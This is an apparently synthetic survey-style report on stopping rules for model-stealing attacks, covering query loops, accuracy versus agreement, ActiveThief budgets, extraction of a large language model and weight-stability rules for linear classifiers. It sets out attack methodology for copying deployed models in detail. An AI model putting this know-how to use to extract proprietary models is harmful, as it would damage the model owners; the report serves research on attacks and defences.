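# Stopping rules for query-based model stealing: when an attacker can judge that a surrogate model has converged

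## Model stealing and the question of when to stop

Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, is an attack in which someone who can use a machine-learning model but cannot see inside it builds a working copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers send inputs to a model over the internet and receive its predictions, usually for a fee per query. A query is one input together with the answer received. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, but each query gives the customer a labelled example, and a customer who gathers enough of these can train their own model. The model under attack is the target model, and the copy is the surrogate model (also called a substitute, thief or clone).

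At 2019 prices, cost gave attackers little reason to limit their queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, listed 0.0001 dollars for an online prediction from Amazon and 0.0005 from Microsoft, so 30,000 queries would have cost between 3 and 15 dollars. Limits on access are a stronger reason. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, cite a survey in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100, whereas most published experiments on stealing image classifiers use between 10,000 and 50,000. An owner who monitors the traffic may also cut off a suspicious customer. An attacker therefore has good reason to stop once more queries would no longer improve the copy, but that point is difficult to recognise.

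### The query loop

The attacks in question work in rounds. The attacker holds a pool of unlabelled inputs, for instance photographs from a public collection, and the pool is larger than the number of queries they can make. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, the preprint of an attack later published as ActiveThief, set out the procedure in five steps:

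1. Pick a random subset of the pool, the seed.
2. Send these inputs to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the surrogate on all the answers collected so far.
4. Run the surrogate over the rest of the pool. This costs no queries, because the attacker owns the surrogate.
5. Use the surrogate's predictions to choose the next batch, and return to step 2.

Suppose the attacker has a query budget of 20,000 and runs ten rounds after the seed. Pal and colleagues reserve a fifth of the budget for a validation set, which they use to compare versions of the surrogate during training, and a tenth for the seed. That leaves 14,000 queries, or 1,400 a round. In each round they train a new surrogate from the same random starting weights, on a larger set of answers than in the round before.

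This is active learning, a family of methods for training a model on few labels by letting the current model select which inputs to have labelled next. In ordinary active learning, a human expert or a laboratory experiment often supplies the labels, whereas here the target model supplies them, including its errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized this correspondence. They define an active learner by where its inputs come from, how it picks among them, and when it stops asking. They report two schools of thought on when to stop, one relying on an internal measure of the learner's stability or confidence and the other on economic and other outside limits.

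### Accuracy and agreement

To say that a copy has stopped improving, one needs a measure of how good it is. The literature uses two. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ for test inputs with their true labels. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\}}{N},$$

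where $\#$ stands for the number of test inputs that meet the condition in braces. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the surrogate labels correctly. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share on which surrogate and target give the same label, right or wrong.

Take ten test inputs, of which the target labels eight correctly, and three possible surrogates.

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Agreement |
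|---|---|---|
| A: repeats all ten of the target's labels | 80% | 100% |
| B: gives the true label every time | 100% | 80% |
| C: right on the target's two errors, wrong on two other inputs | 80% | 60% |

A and C have the same accuracy, but A copies the target's behaviour on these inputs perfectly and C copies it poorly. B is more accurate than A but a worse copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that accuracy and agreement with the target conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. They say that accuracy matters to an attacker who wants a free classifier, while agreement matters to one preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the target.

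Accuracy and agreement can differ only on inputs that the target labels wrongly, so the gap between them is never larger than the target's error rate. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target reached 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, so the two measures had to lie within 4.25 percentage points of each other. A surrogate trained on 4,000 answers had 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% agreement. When the target is accurate, it therefore matters little whether an attacker looks for a plateau in accuracy or in agreement.

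### Measuring the surrogate's uncertainty

Step 5 of the loop needs a way to rank inputs, and the usual one is by how unsure the surrogate is about them. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_k$ be the probabilities that the surrogate assigns to the $k$ classes for one input, sorted from the largest down. Three measures are common:

- Least confidence, $1 - p_1$, is high when even the favourite class has a low probability.
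- Margin, $p_1 - p_2$, is low when the top two classes are close.
- Entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, uses all the probabilities and is high when they are spread evenly.

For the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the first term of the entropy is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.095$ and the other two are about 0.150 each, so the total is 0.39 nats (the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm). The next table compares this case with two less certain ones.

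| Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

All three measures rank the first case as the most certain. The second is the most uncertain by margin, because two classes are tied, while the third is the most uncertain by least confidence and entropy. The choice of measure may matter little for picking queries in practice. Psathas, in *Decreasing Model Stealing Querying for Black Box Adversarial Attacks*, a bachelor's dissertation at Delft, found that all three performed similarly on two image datasets and beat random selection.

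Entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely. This maximum is about 1.10 nats for three classes and 2.30 nats for ten. An entropy of 0.39 nats is therefore over a third of the maximum in a three-class task but only about a sixth of it in a ten-class task, so an attacker cannot simply reuse a cut-off in nats from one task in the other.

These measures need only the surrogate's own output, so an attacker could also use them to decide when to stop, but they are less trustworthy for that purpose. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), who compared stopping rules for active learning in *Hitting the Target*, warn that the probabilities such models produce may be too high or too low, though still good enough to point the learner towards informative inputs. Choosing a batch depends only on how the inputs rank, but a rule that stops once uncertainty falls below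 a fixed threshold depends on the uncertainty values themselves, which can be low even when the surrogate is wrong.

### Two meanings of "converged"

Papers on model stealing use the word "converged" for two different events. One happens in step 3, where the attacker passes repeatedly over a fixed set of answers, adjusting the surrogate's weights, until further passes bring no gain. Pal and colleagues allow up to 1,000 passes per round and stop early if the score on the validation set has not improved for 100 passes (20 for text). This "early stopping" saves computing time but no queries, because the attacker has already made them.

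The other event is the convergence of the whole loop, when further answers from the target would no longer improve the surrogate. This report covers only this second meaning. Oliynyk and colleagues use it when they distinguish the number of queries an attack needs, which depends on when the surrogate converges, from the query budget, which is an external limit set by money, access restrictions or monitoring. Authors often report only the budget, and the surrogate may have stopped improving well before the budget ran out.

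A surrogate can converge in the first sense while still being far from convergence in the second. Jagielski and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 surrogates on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 answers and reached accuracies of 53.35%, 73.47% and 86.51%. Training had run to completion each time, yet going from 1,000 to 4,000 answers added 13 points. When they repeated the experiment with MixMatch, a method that also trains on guessed labels for the inputs the attacker has not queried, the accuracies were 87.98%, 90.63% and 93.29%. The same 3,000 extra answers now added less than 3 points. The point at which more queries stop helping therefore depends on the training method as well as the target, and probably also on the pool and how the attacker chooses from it.

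### The full-data ceiling

The full-data ceiling is the accuracy or agreement the surrogate would reach if the attacker queried the whole pool and trained on every answer. It is the natural benchmark for a stopping rule. A good rule ends the querying when the surrogate is close to this ceiling and much of the pool is still unused.

The ceiling can lie well below the target's own accuracy. In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the target's top-5 accuracy was 97.2%, the share of images for which the true class was among its five most probable. The pool was ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million images. With the whole pool labelled by the target, the best surrogate reached 94.26%, about 3 points lower than the target. A network of the same design trained on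 ImageNet's true labels reached 93.70%, which suggests that the pool and the surrogate's design limited its accuracy more than the quality of the target's labels did.

Agreement between the surrogate and the target has a ceiling, even when the attacker has ideal data. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's exact training inputs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and agreement on the test set reached about 93.4%. When they also matched the target's random starting weights and the order of the training data, agreement rose only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny irregularities in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) also found, in *Attackers Can Do Better*, that surrogates reproduce the target's correct labels much better than its mistakes, so a target that makes many mistakes is harder to copy faithfully.

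A surrogate can therefore converge and still be inaccurate. In Psathas's set-up, after querying the whole dataset, the surrogate reached 98.19% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 62.52% on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST surrogate had nothing left to gain from the queried dataset.

Formal definitions of the attack tend to leave out the ceiling on agreement. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), for example, an attack succeeds if it reaches an agreement of at least $t$ on a validation set within $q$ queries. This works as a stopping rule only if $t$ is well chosen. If $t$ is above the ceiling, the attacker uses all $q$ queries without reaching the goal, and if $t$ is far below it, the attacker stops while more queries would still improve the surrogate. The attacker can be sure of the ceiling only by querying the whole pool, which they hope to avoid.

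### Signals and conditions

A stopping rule has two parts, which Pullar-Strecker and colleagues call a metric and a condition. The metric, here called the signal, is a number $s_i$ that the attacker computes after round $i$ from the answers so far, the unqueried inputs and the surrogate. The average entropy over the unqueried inputs is one example. The condition takes the signals up to that round and returns yes (stop) or no (continue). Separating the two is useful because either can fail independently. The signal may not change visibly near the point where the surrogate's accuracy levels off, or it may change there but the condition may not detect the change reliably.

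Conditions differ in whether they look at the signal's level or at its movement. For a signal that falls as the surrogate improves, a level rule stops at the first round where

$$s_i \le \tau,$$

and a change rule stops at the first round where

$$|s_i - s_{i-1}| \le \alpha.$$

The attacker has to choose the thresholds $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and a larger value of either ends the querying earlier. The rule Psathas proposed for ActiveThief is a change rule that halts when the drop in entropy becomes too small.

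Suppose the signal over six rounds is 1.20, 0.80, 0.62, 0.60, 0.45, 0.41. A level rule with $\tau = 0.5$ stops after the fifth round. With $\tau = 0.3$ it has not stopped by the sixth, and if the signal settles at 0.4 it never will. A change rule with $\alpha = 0.05$ stops after the fourth round, because the signal moved by only 0.02, just before a large drop. These problems are typical of the two kinds of rule. To set a level rule, the attacker needs some idea of how low the signal can go on this task with this pool. A change rule doesn't require that knowledge, but it can stop during a temporary pause. It is also sensitive to batch size, since a smaller batch usually moves the signal less, whether or not the surrogate has much left to learn.

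Pullar-Strecker and colleagues sort their rules somewhat differently, by whether the condition looks for a threshold, a flat stretch or a peak. Two of the rules they class as "threshold" use a signal that measures change. One of these compares the labels that successive surrogates assign to the unlabelled inputs and stops when none has changed. Here that counts as a change rule, because it detects that the surrogate has stopped changing.

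### What the attacker cannot see

None of this would be necessary if the attacker could plot agreement against the number of queries and watch the curve flatten. Researchers can plot this curve because they built the target themselves. Pal and colleagues, for instance, measured agreement on the test portion of the target's own dataset. A real attacker may have no such data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that none of the commercial interfaces they examined would check whether a copy is correct.

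Plotting accuracy requires true labels, which the target cannot supply. Oliynyk and colleagues note that accuracy may be impossible to measure against a real commercial service. Agreement with the target is easier to measure because it requires only inputs and the target's answers. However, each answer requires another query, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting validation queries towards the budget. For ordinary active learning, Pullar-Strecker and colleagues say that obtaining a labelled validation set defeats the purpose of the method.

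The attacker also has to measure agreement on inputs like those the target was built for. An attacker who validates on part of the pool, as Pal and colleagues do during training, learns how well the surrogate matches the target on the pool. If the pool consists of general photographs and the target classifies traffic signs, agreement on the pool may differ greatly from agreement on traffic signs. In the experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attackers whose data was simpler than the target's tended to overestimate their success, and attackers with more complex data tended to underestimate it. With a level rule, the first kind of attacker would stop too early and the second too late. A change rule would avoid this problem if the error stayed the same from round to round, because the estimates would still level off at the right time. An attacker without test data from the target's domain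 cannot check whether the error is constant.

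## Fixed query budgets in ActiveThief and later attacks

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of queries before the attack begins, as ActiveThief does. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) measured agreement at five budgets and again with the whole pool queried, so their results also show how much agreement an attacker loses by stopping at each budget.

### How ActiveThief spends its budget

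The attacker needs no data from the target's domain. The pool is 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, without their labels, for image targets and 89,000 Wikipedia sentences for text targets. The image targets classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The text targets classify film reviews and news. In the main experiments the target returns only its top label.

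The attacker fixes the query budget and the number of rounds before the first query. With the split described earlier (a fifth for validation, a tenth for the seed), a budget of 30,000 queries over ten rounds gives 6,000 for validation, 3,000 for the seed and 2,100 per round. The attacker retrains the surrogate from scratch in each round and stops after the tenth, whether or not the latest batches improved it. Early stopping ends only the training within a round, not the querying.

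An attacker could have used the validation set to decide when to stop. The target has already labelled those 6,000 inputs, so the attacker can score each round's surrogate on them without further queries and compare the scores across rounds. Pal and colleagues used them only to pick the best version of the surrogate within a round, and the stopping rule that Psathas later added to ActiveThief uses entropy instead. Reserving the validation set in advance also reduces the number of queries that an early stop saves. An attacker who planned for 30,000 queries and quit after the fifth round would have made 19,500, and 31% of them would have gone to validation.

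Pal and colleagues compared five ways of choosing each batch:

- Random selection ignores the surrogate.
- The uncertainty strategy takes the inputs with the highest entropy.
- K-center looks for variety. It repeatedly takes the input whose predicted probabilities lie farthest from those of every input already chosen.
- DFAL (DeepFool-based active learning) estimates how small a change to an input would flip the surrogate's label, and takes the inputs that need the smallest change. These lie close to the border between two classes.
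- DFAL+K-center draws up a shortlist with DFAL and then applies K-center to it, to avoid querying near-duplicates.

The two strategies that use DFAL are hard to adapt to text, so the text experiments cover only the other three.

### How close 30,000 queries come to the ceiling

The table shows the best agreement any strategy reached at the smallest and largest budgets, alongside the full-data ceiling. The last column is the agreement at 30,000 queries divided by that ceiling.

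| Target's task | Best at 10,000 | Best at 30,000 | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.80% | 98.18% | 98.54% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 64.20% | 78.36% | 84.99% | 92.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 72.71% | 86.71% | 93.68% | 92.6% |
| MR (film reviews) | 77.19% | 83.96% | 86.21% | 97.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 77.67% | 82.90% | 86.38% | 96.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 75.87% | 87.04% | 90.07% | 96.6% |

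The same budget was more than enough for MNIST but too small for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST, DFAL+K-center reached 97.64% at 15,000 queries, and after 30,000, querying the remaining three quarters of the pool would have added only 0.36 points. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the surrogate was still almost 7 points short.

Expressing agreement as a percentage of the ceiling can make that shortfall look smaller than it is. At 30,000 queries, the GTSRB surrogate had reached 92.6% of the ceiling, but it disagreed with the target on 13.29% of the test images, more than twice the 6.32% at the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate disagreed with the target 44% more often than at the ceiling.

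Pal and colleagues conclude that an attacker should make "as many queries as possible", since agreement tends to rise with the budget. They also call the agreement reached with 30% of the pool comparable to that from the full pool. This is true for MNIST, so making as many queries as possible is poor advice there, at least for an attacker who pays per query. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, "comparable" overstates how close the two results are.

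The ceilings are uncertain. In their 2019 preprint, Pal and colleagues list the same results at the five budgets beside ceilings from a pool of 100,000 images: 98.81% for MNIST, 81.57% for CIFAR-10 and 91.42% for GTSRB. Against these ceilings, the CIFAR-10 surrogate falls 3.21 points short instead of 6.63, and reaches 96.1% of the ceiling instead of 92.2%. A larger pool probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of ceilings, but the MNIST ceiling was lower with the larger pool, so chance seems to have played a part too.

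The right budget also depends on what the target returns. When the target returned full class probabilities, 10,000 queries gave 77.29% agreement on CIFAR-10 and 86.90% on GTSRB, about what the label-only attacker achieved with 30,000. On MNIST, 10,000 queries gave 98.61%, slightly above the highest label-only agreement in the published paper. An attacker who bases a budget on the label-only experiments could make three times as many queries as needed against a target that returns probabilities.

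### A marginal-gain rule on the CIFAR-10 results

Instead of fixing a query budget, an attacker could continue only while each new batch of queries improves the surrogate enough. The DFAL+K-center results on CIFAR-10 show how this rule can fail.

| Queries | Agreement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61.52% | |
| 15,000 | 71.14% | 9.62 |
| 20,000 | 73.47% | 2.33 |
| 25,000 | 74.23% | 0.76 |
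| 30,000 | 78.36% | 4.13 |

Suppose the attacker stops once 5,000 more queries add less than one point. Going from 20,000 to 25,000 queries adds only 0.76 points, so the attacker stops at 25,000. The next 5,000 queries would have added 4.13 points, more than four times the attacker's threshold.

Stopping at 30,000 queries would have been easier to defend. The remaining 6.63 points up to the ceiling took another 90,000 queries, an average of 0.37 points per 5,000, well below the gain needed to justify their price. But the surrogate would still have been far from converged at 30,000. A marginal-gain rule stops the attack when further queries are no longer worth their price, which can happen long before the surrogate has learned all it can from the pool.

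Five strategies on three image datasets give fifteen such series, and the one-point rule would end seven of these attacks before 30,000 queries. On MNIST, the easy target, it would end all five at 15,000 or 20,000 queries, with agreement between 0.53 and 2.29 points lower than at 30,000. On GTSRB it would end only the DFAL attack, at 25,000 queries, and the attacker would lose nothing because agreement was 0.43 points higher there than at 30,000. The seventh is the CIFAR-10 attack in the table, a hard target on which stopping early loses the most agreement.

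A real attacker could not apply the rule in this form, because they lack the target's test set. Even with the advantage of a perfect signal, the rule fails in this example.

### Noise between runs

Each budget was a separate run, so the surrogate at 25,000 queries was not a continuation of the one at 20,000. Each run had its own seed, validation set and batch size (1,750 queries per round for a budget of 25,000, and 2,100 for 30,000). The differences between neighbouring budgets therefore mix the effect of more queries with differences between runs.

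With the uncertainty strategy on MNIST, the surrogate's agreement at the five budgets was 94.64%, 97.43%, 96.77%, 97.29% and 97.38%. The dip at 20,000 queries amounts to 66 of the 10,000 test images. It is probably noise, because 5,000 extra answers are unlikely to have made the surrogate worse. An attacker who treated the dip as real would conclude that the surrogate had peaked at 15,000 queries.

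Other dips are larger. With random selection on IMDB, agreement fell from 78.79% at 15,000 queries to 74.70% at 20,000, then rose to 80.71% at 25,000. That 4.09-point fall is about as large as the jump in the CIFAR-10 example, so the jump may partly reflect an unlucky CIFAR-10 run at 25,000 queries. Some of the jump was probably real, since random selection, uncertainty and K-center also gained between 1.49 and 3.55 points over the same step, and only DFAL declined, by 0.41 points.

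One remedy is to stop only after two small gains in a row. Under this rule, the CIFAR-10 attacker would not have stopped at 25,000 queries. However, the rule requires at least one more batch of queries after the surrogate has levelled off. On MNIST with DFAL+K-center, the attacker would have stopped at 25,000 queries instead of 20,000 and gained nothing from the extra 5,000.

A single continuing attack should be less noisy than separate attacks because each round adds to the same set of answers, though retraining from scratch still causes some variation between rounds. More rounds would give the attacker more chances to stop, and they require extra training time but no extra queries. The experiments suggest that they don't hurt agreement. Doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 at a budget of 10,000 raised agreement on MNIST from 95.80% to 96.74% and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

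### How later attacks choose the number of queries

Most later papers also named a query budget. In their 2025 review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues wanted to compare how many queries the attacks need. They recorded the largest number used in each paper instead, because the number an attack actually requires was hard to derive from the information reported. Some papers gave no information about queries at all.

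In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues list four ways an author can choose the number of queries: set a budget in advance, query until the surrogate converges, use the same number as an earlier attack, or use as many as it takes to match an earlier attack's performance. Only the second depends on whether the surrogate has stopped improving, and the example they cite for it is an attack that uses no real data. Reusing an earlier paper's number allows a fair comparison, but it also carries over any arbitrariness in that number. The review leaves open why authors choose the exact numbers they do.

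The query budget also depends on what data the attacker has. An attacker who uses real images can't query more of them than the dataset contains, whereas attacks that use artificial inputs often make millions of queries. This may partly explain why hardly any of the reviewed experiments used between 50,000 and 100,000 queries.

To make budgets easier to compare across tasks, Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. Most attacks with real images used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example. An attacker cannot use this ratio to decide when to stop. ActiveThief's 30,000 queries were about 0.6 per training image for MNIST, 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and almost 1 for GTSRB, yet the MNIST surrogate came closest to the ceiling. An attacker also rarely knows how large the target's training set was.

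Fixed budgets were still common in 2026. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, tests extraction with exactly 500 queries and calls the budget "inseparable from the reported fidelity". The caveat is fair, but testing at a single budget cannot show whether the surrogate was still improving. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compares ActiveThief with random querying at five budgets on an income dataset.

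### Three budgets against a language model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also fix query budgets in advance in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a large comparison of attacks on language models. They give most attacks 1,000 queries and test four of them at 100 and 10,000 as well. The target is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each surrogate starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

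The design removes one source of noise that affects ActiveThief's figures. Liu and colleagues put the pool of 100,000 prompts in a fixed order and take the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. They then train a new surrogate for each attack and budget. SeqKD and SODA use these prompts unchanged. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the target's answers, and SODA then also trains it to prefer those answers to its own. Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates and keeps only the extracted answer text. QEDKS writes its own queries, including follow-up questions.

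Language models produce free text, so agreement on a label is no longer enough. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests, and the similarity between the surrogate's and the target's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. They measure similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. In the rescaled form used here, a higher score means more similar answers, and scores can fall below zero. Each cell below gives the results at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

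| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Similarity to the target's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70, 61.10, 60.54 | 0.343, 0.337, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86, 61.12, 61.44 | 0.344, 0.338, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68, 61.05, 56.30 | 0.337, 0.073, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88, 59.10, 57.69 | 0.350, 0.349, 0.350 |

Accuracy hardly rose with a hundred times as many queries, and for two of the four attacks it fell by 2 to 5 points. Similarity fell sharply for three of the four. SeqKD's surrogate also became repetitive, with the share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers rising from 12% to 46%. An excessive budget wasted money in ActiveThief, but here it also made the surrogate worse.

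SeqKD's flat accuracy would satisfy a change rule, but it probably has a cause other than convergence. SeqKD trains on the answers once, in batches of 32, so 100 answers produce only three or four weight updates. At that budget, the surrogate must be nearly identical to the attacker's starting model, which was already competent at these tests. Its accuracy was level from the start because the attack had little to add. An attacker watching only accuracy would also miss the fall in similarity between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, so the choice of signal matters as much as the threshold.

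The results don't show how many queries would have been best, because the budgets are a factor of ten apart and the decline could begin anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Liu and colleagues also kept the final version of every surrogate, whereas ActiveThief keeps the one with the best validation score. Some of the decline may come from this training procedure, and a validation set might have prevented it.

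### Reporting the whole query curve

A result at one query budget gives the agreement between copy and target only at that budget. *SoK*, a review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its predictions, recommends that researchers also publish an "anytime fidelity curve". This plots agreement against the number of target queries, so readers can see how good the copy would have been had the attack ended at any point. The review also recommends comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same agreement.

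Their reason is that a final score can hide whether an attack saves ten queries or millions. In one experiment they cite, an attacker who received gradients (how the target's output responds to small changes in each input value) brought a digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries, while an attacker who received only labels needed 1,000. If both had used a fixed budget of several thousand queries, the difference might have nearly disappeared from the final scores.

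For stopping, the curve would allow readers to test a rule after the fact. Let $F(q)$ be the agreement after $q$ queries, $Q$ the size of the pool, and $q^*$ the point where the rule stops. Then

$$\text{queries saved} = 1 - \frac{q^*}{Q}, \qquad \text{agreement lost} = F(Q) - F(q^*).$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, stopping at 25,000 queries leaves 79% of the pool unqueried and loses 10.76 points of agreement. Readers can judge the rule only because Pal and colleagues published a ceiling and results on both sides of the stopping point. A reader who had only the result at 25,000 could not have known that agreement would rise again.

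A curve may also have no plateau. For a simple surrogate (logistic regression) trained on random queries, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* predicts that disagreement with the target falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries. Under that law, an attacker with 20% disagreement at 10,000 queries needs 40,000 to reach 10% and 160,000 to reach 5%. The surrogate keeps improving, but each additional point of agreement takes more queries than the last, so the attacker has to decide when the improvement no longer justifies the queries. Disagreement can fall faster in practice. On one of the paper's seven datasets, doubling the queries cut it by slightly more than half.

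Because runs differ, a curve also needs some measure of its noise. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, plots agreement against the budget with a band showing the standard error over ten sets of starting inputs. The band helps to distinguish a real plateau from a chance pause, but it describes the uncertainty of the ten-attack average. An attacker usually runs only one attack, and single runs scatter about three times as widely as the band ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). A rule that works on the averaged curve may therefore stop a single attack at the wrong time.

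Pal and colleagues published some of the data needed to compare stopping rules in 2020. For the budget of 20,000 queries, they plotted agreement after every round of the same attack, starting at 6,000 queries, which covered the validation set and the seed. The curves stop at a sixth of the image pool. A proper comparison of stopping rules would have to continue to the end of the pool and record, at each point, the signals that an attacker could compute, such as the surrogate's average entropy on the inputs not yet queried. Readers could then check whether a signal levels off when agreement does.

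## Stopping when the weights of a linear classifier settle

An attacker who uses a fixed query budget ignores how the surrogate is developing. The attacker could instead watch the surrogate's weights and stop when new answers hardly change them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers, which are simple enough that a researcher who knows the target can measure exactly how far the surrogate was from it when the querying stopped.

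Their attacker has no pool of existing inputs to draw on and instead makes up each input, which active-learning researchers call query synthesis. The attacker can therefore choose the query whose answer will be most informative.

### A formal definition of extraction

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment. Fix a class of models $\mathcal F$, for instance all linear classifiers with 64 input features, and an error function Err that measures how far a surrogate is from the target $f^*$. The attacker knows the class but not which member of it is the target. They make at most $q$ queries and then output a surrogate $\hat f$. This is an $\varepsilon$-extraction with $q$ queries and confidence $\gamma$ if

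$$\Pr[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f^* \in \mathcal F,$$

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices.

The attacker cannot compute Err, because it depends on the target, and the setting excludes equivalence queries, which would reveal whether a finished surrogate is correct. But the definition of $\varepsilon$-extraction covers every target in the class, so if a method provably achieves it with $q$ queries, the attacker can make $q$ queries and stop without checking the surrogate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any query-synthesis learning algorithm with a proven query count gives such an attack with the same count. The guarantee fails if the target is outside the class, for example if the attacker assumes a linear classifier and the owner uses a decision tree.

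### Two cases where the attacker knows the remaining error

Suppose the target takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns −1 below some threshold $\theta$ and +1 from $\theta$ upwards. The attacker can find $\theta$ by binary search. If $\theta = 0.3$, a query at 0.5 returns +1, so $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5. A query at 0.25 returns −1, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the interval, so after $m$ queries its length is $2^{-m}$. Ten queries leave an interval of length 1/1024, just below 0.001.

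The attacker knows that $\theta$ is in this interval, so guessing the midpoint limits the error to 0.0005. They can stop once the interval is short enough. With random inputs, the same precision would take on the order of a thousand queries.

If the target returns a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs plus a constant instead of a label, each answer gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ suitably chosen queries determine all of them. With 64 features, the attacker stops after 65 queries with no error.

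### How many queries a halfspace takes

A linear classifier that returns only a label gives away much less per query. Such a classifier, also called a halfspace, has the form

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle),$$

where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the sum of the inputs weighted by $w$. The weight vector $w$ has length 1, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the surrogate by its geometric error, $\lVert w^* - w\rVert_2$, the straight-line distance between the target's weights $w^*$ and the surrogate's.

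A geometric error of 0.001 corresponds to an angle of about 0.06 degrees between the two weight vectors. If inputs were spread evenly across all directions, the two models would disagree on about 0.03% of them. Real inputs are not spread this evenly, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that geometric error often does not correlate directly with the ordinary error rate. If most real inputs lie close to the border between the classes, even a small angle can change many labels.

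They used two learning algorithms. One, from *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015), works with the version space, the set of all weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. Ideally, each query would halve the volume of this space, as each step of binary search halves an interval, and the attacker would stop once the volume fell below some tolerance. That is rarely practical, so the algorithm approximates the version space by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it and chooses queries that cut the ellipsoid across its longest axes.

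They cut the long axes because an attacker who stopped when the volume was small could still have a large error. A region one unit long and a millionth of a unit wide has almost no area, yet two weight vectors inside it can be one unit apart.

In their experiments, the error after $m$ queries was about $e^{-m/2d}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about

$$m \approx 2d \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

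queries. For 64 features and an error of 0.001, this gives 884. Halving the error takes another 89 queries, however small the error already is. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. As *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) explains, describing a halfspace to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and a two-way label supplies at most one bit.

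### The weight-stability rule

In their main experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues stopped when $\lVert w^* - w\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$. A real attacker cannot do this, because $w^*$ is what they are trying to steal. In an appendix, the paper tests a rule that needs only the surrogate's weights. Let $w_i$ be the weights after round $i$, and let

$$S_i = \lVert w_{i+1} - w_i \rVert_2$$

be the size of the latest step. The attacker stops once $S_i \le \tau$ for $N$ rounds in a row. This is a change rule with some patience built in. The paper does not give the value of $\tau$.

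The table shows the results with the version-space algorithm. The last column gives the number of queries needed to reach an error of 0.001 when the experimenter uses the true weights to decide when to stop.

| Dataset (features) | N = 10 | N = 20 | Queries for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (64) | 493 queries, error 0.0077 | 503 queries, error 0.0073 | 700 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 241 queries, error 0.0047 | 252 queries, error 0.0031 | 300 |
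| Adult income (14) | 117 queries, error 0.0019 | 127 queries, error 0.0012 | 135 |
| Wine (13) | 120 queries, error 0.0016 | 130 queries, error 0.0012 | 135 |

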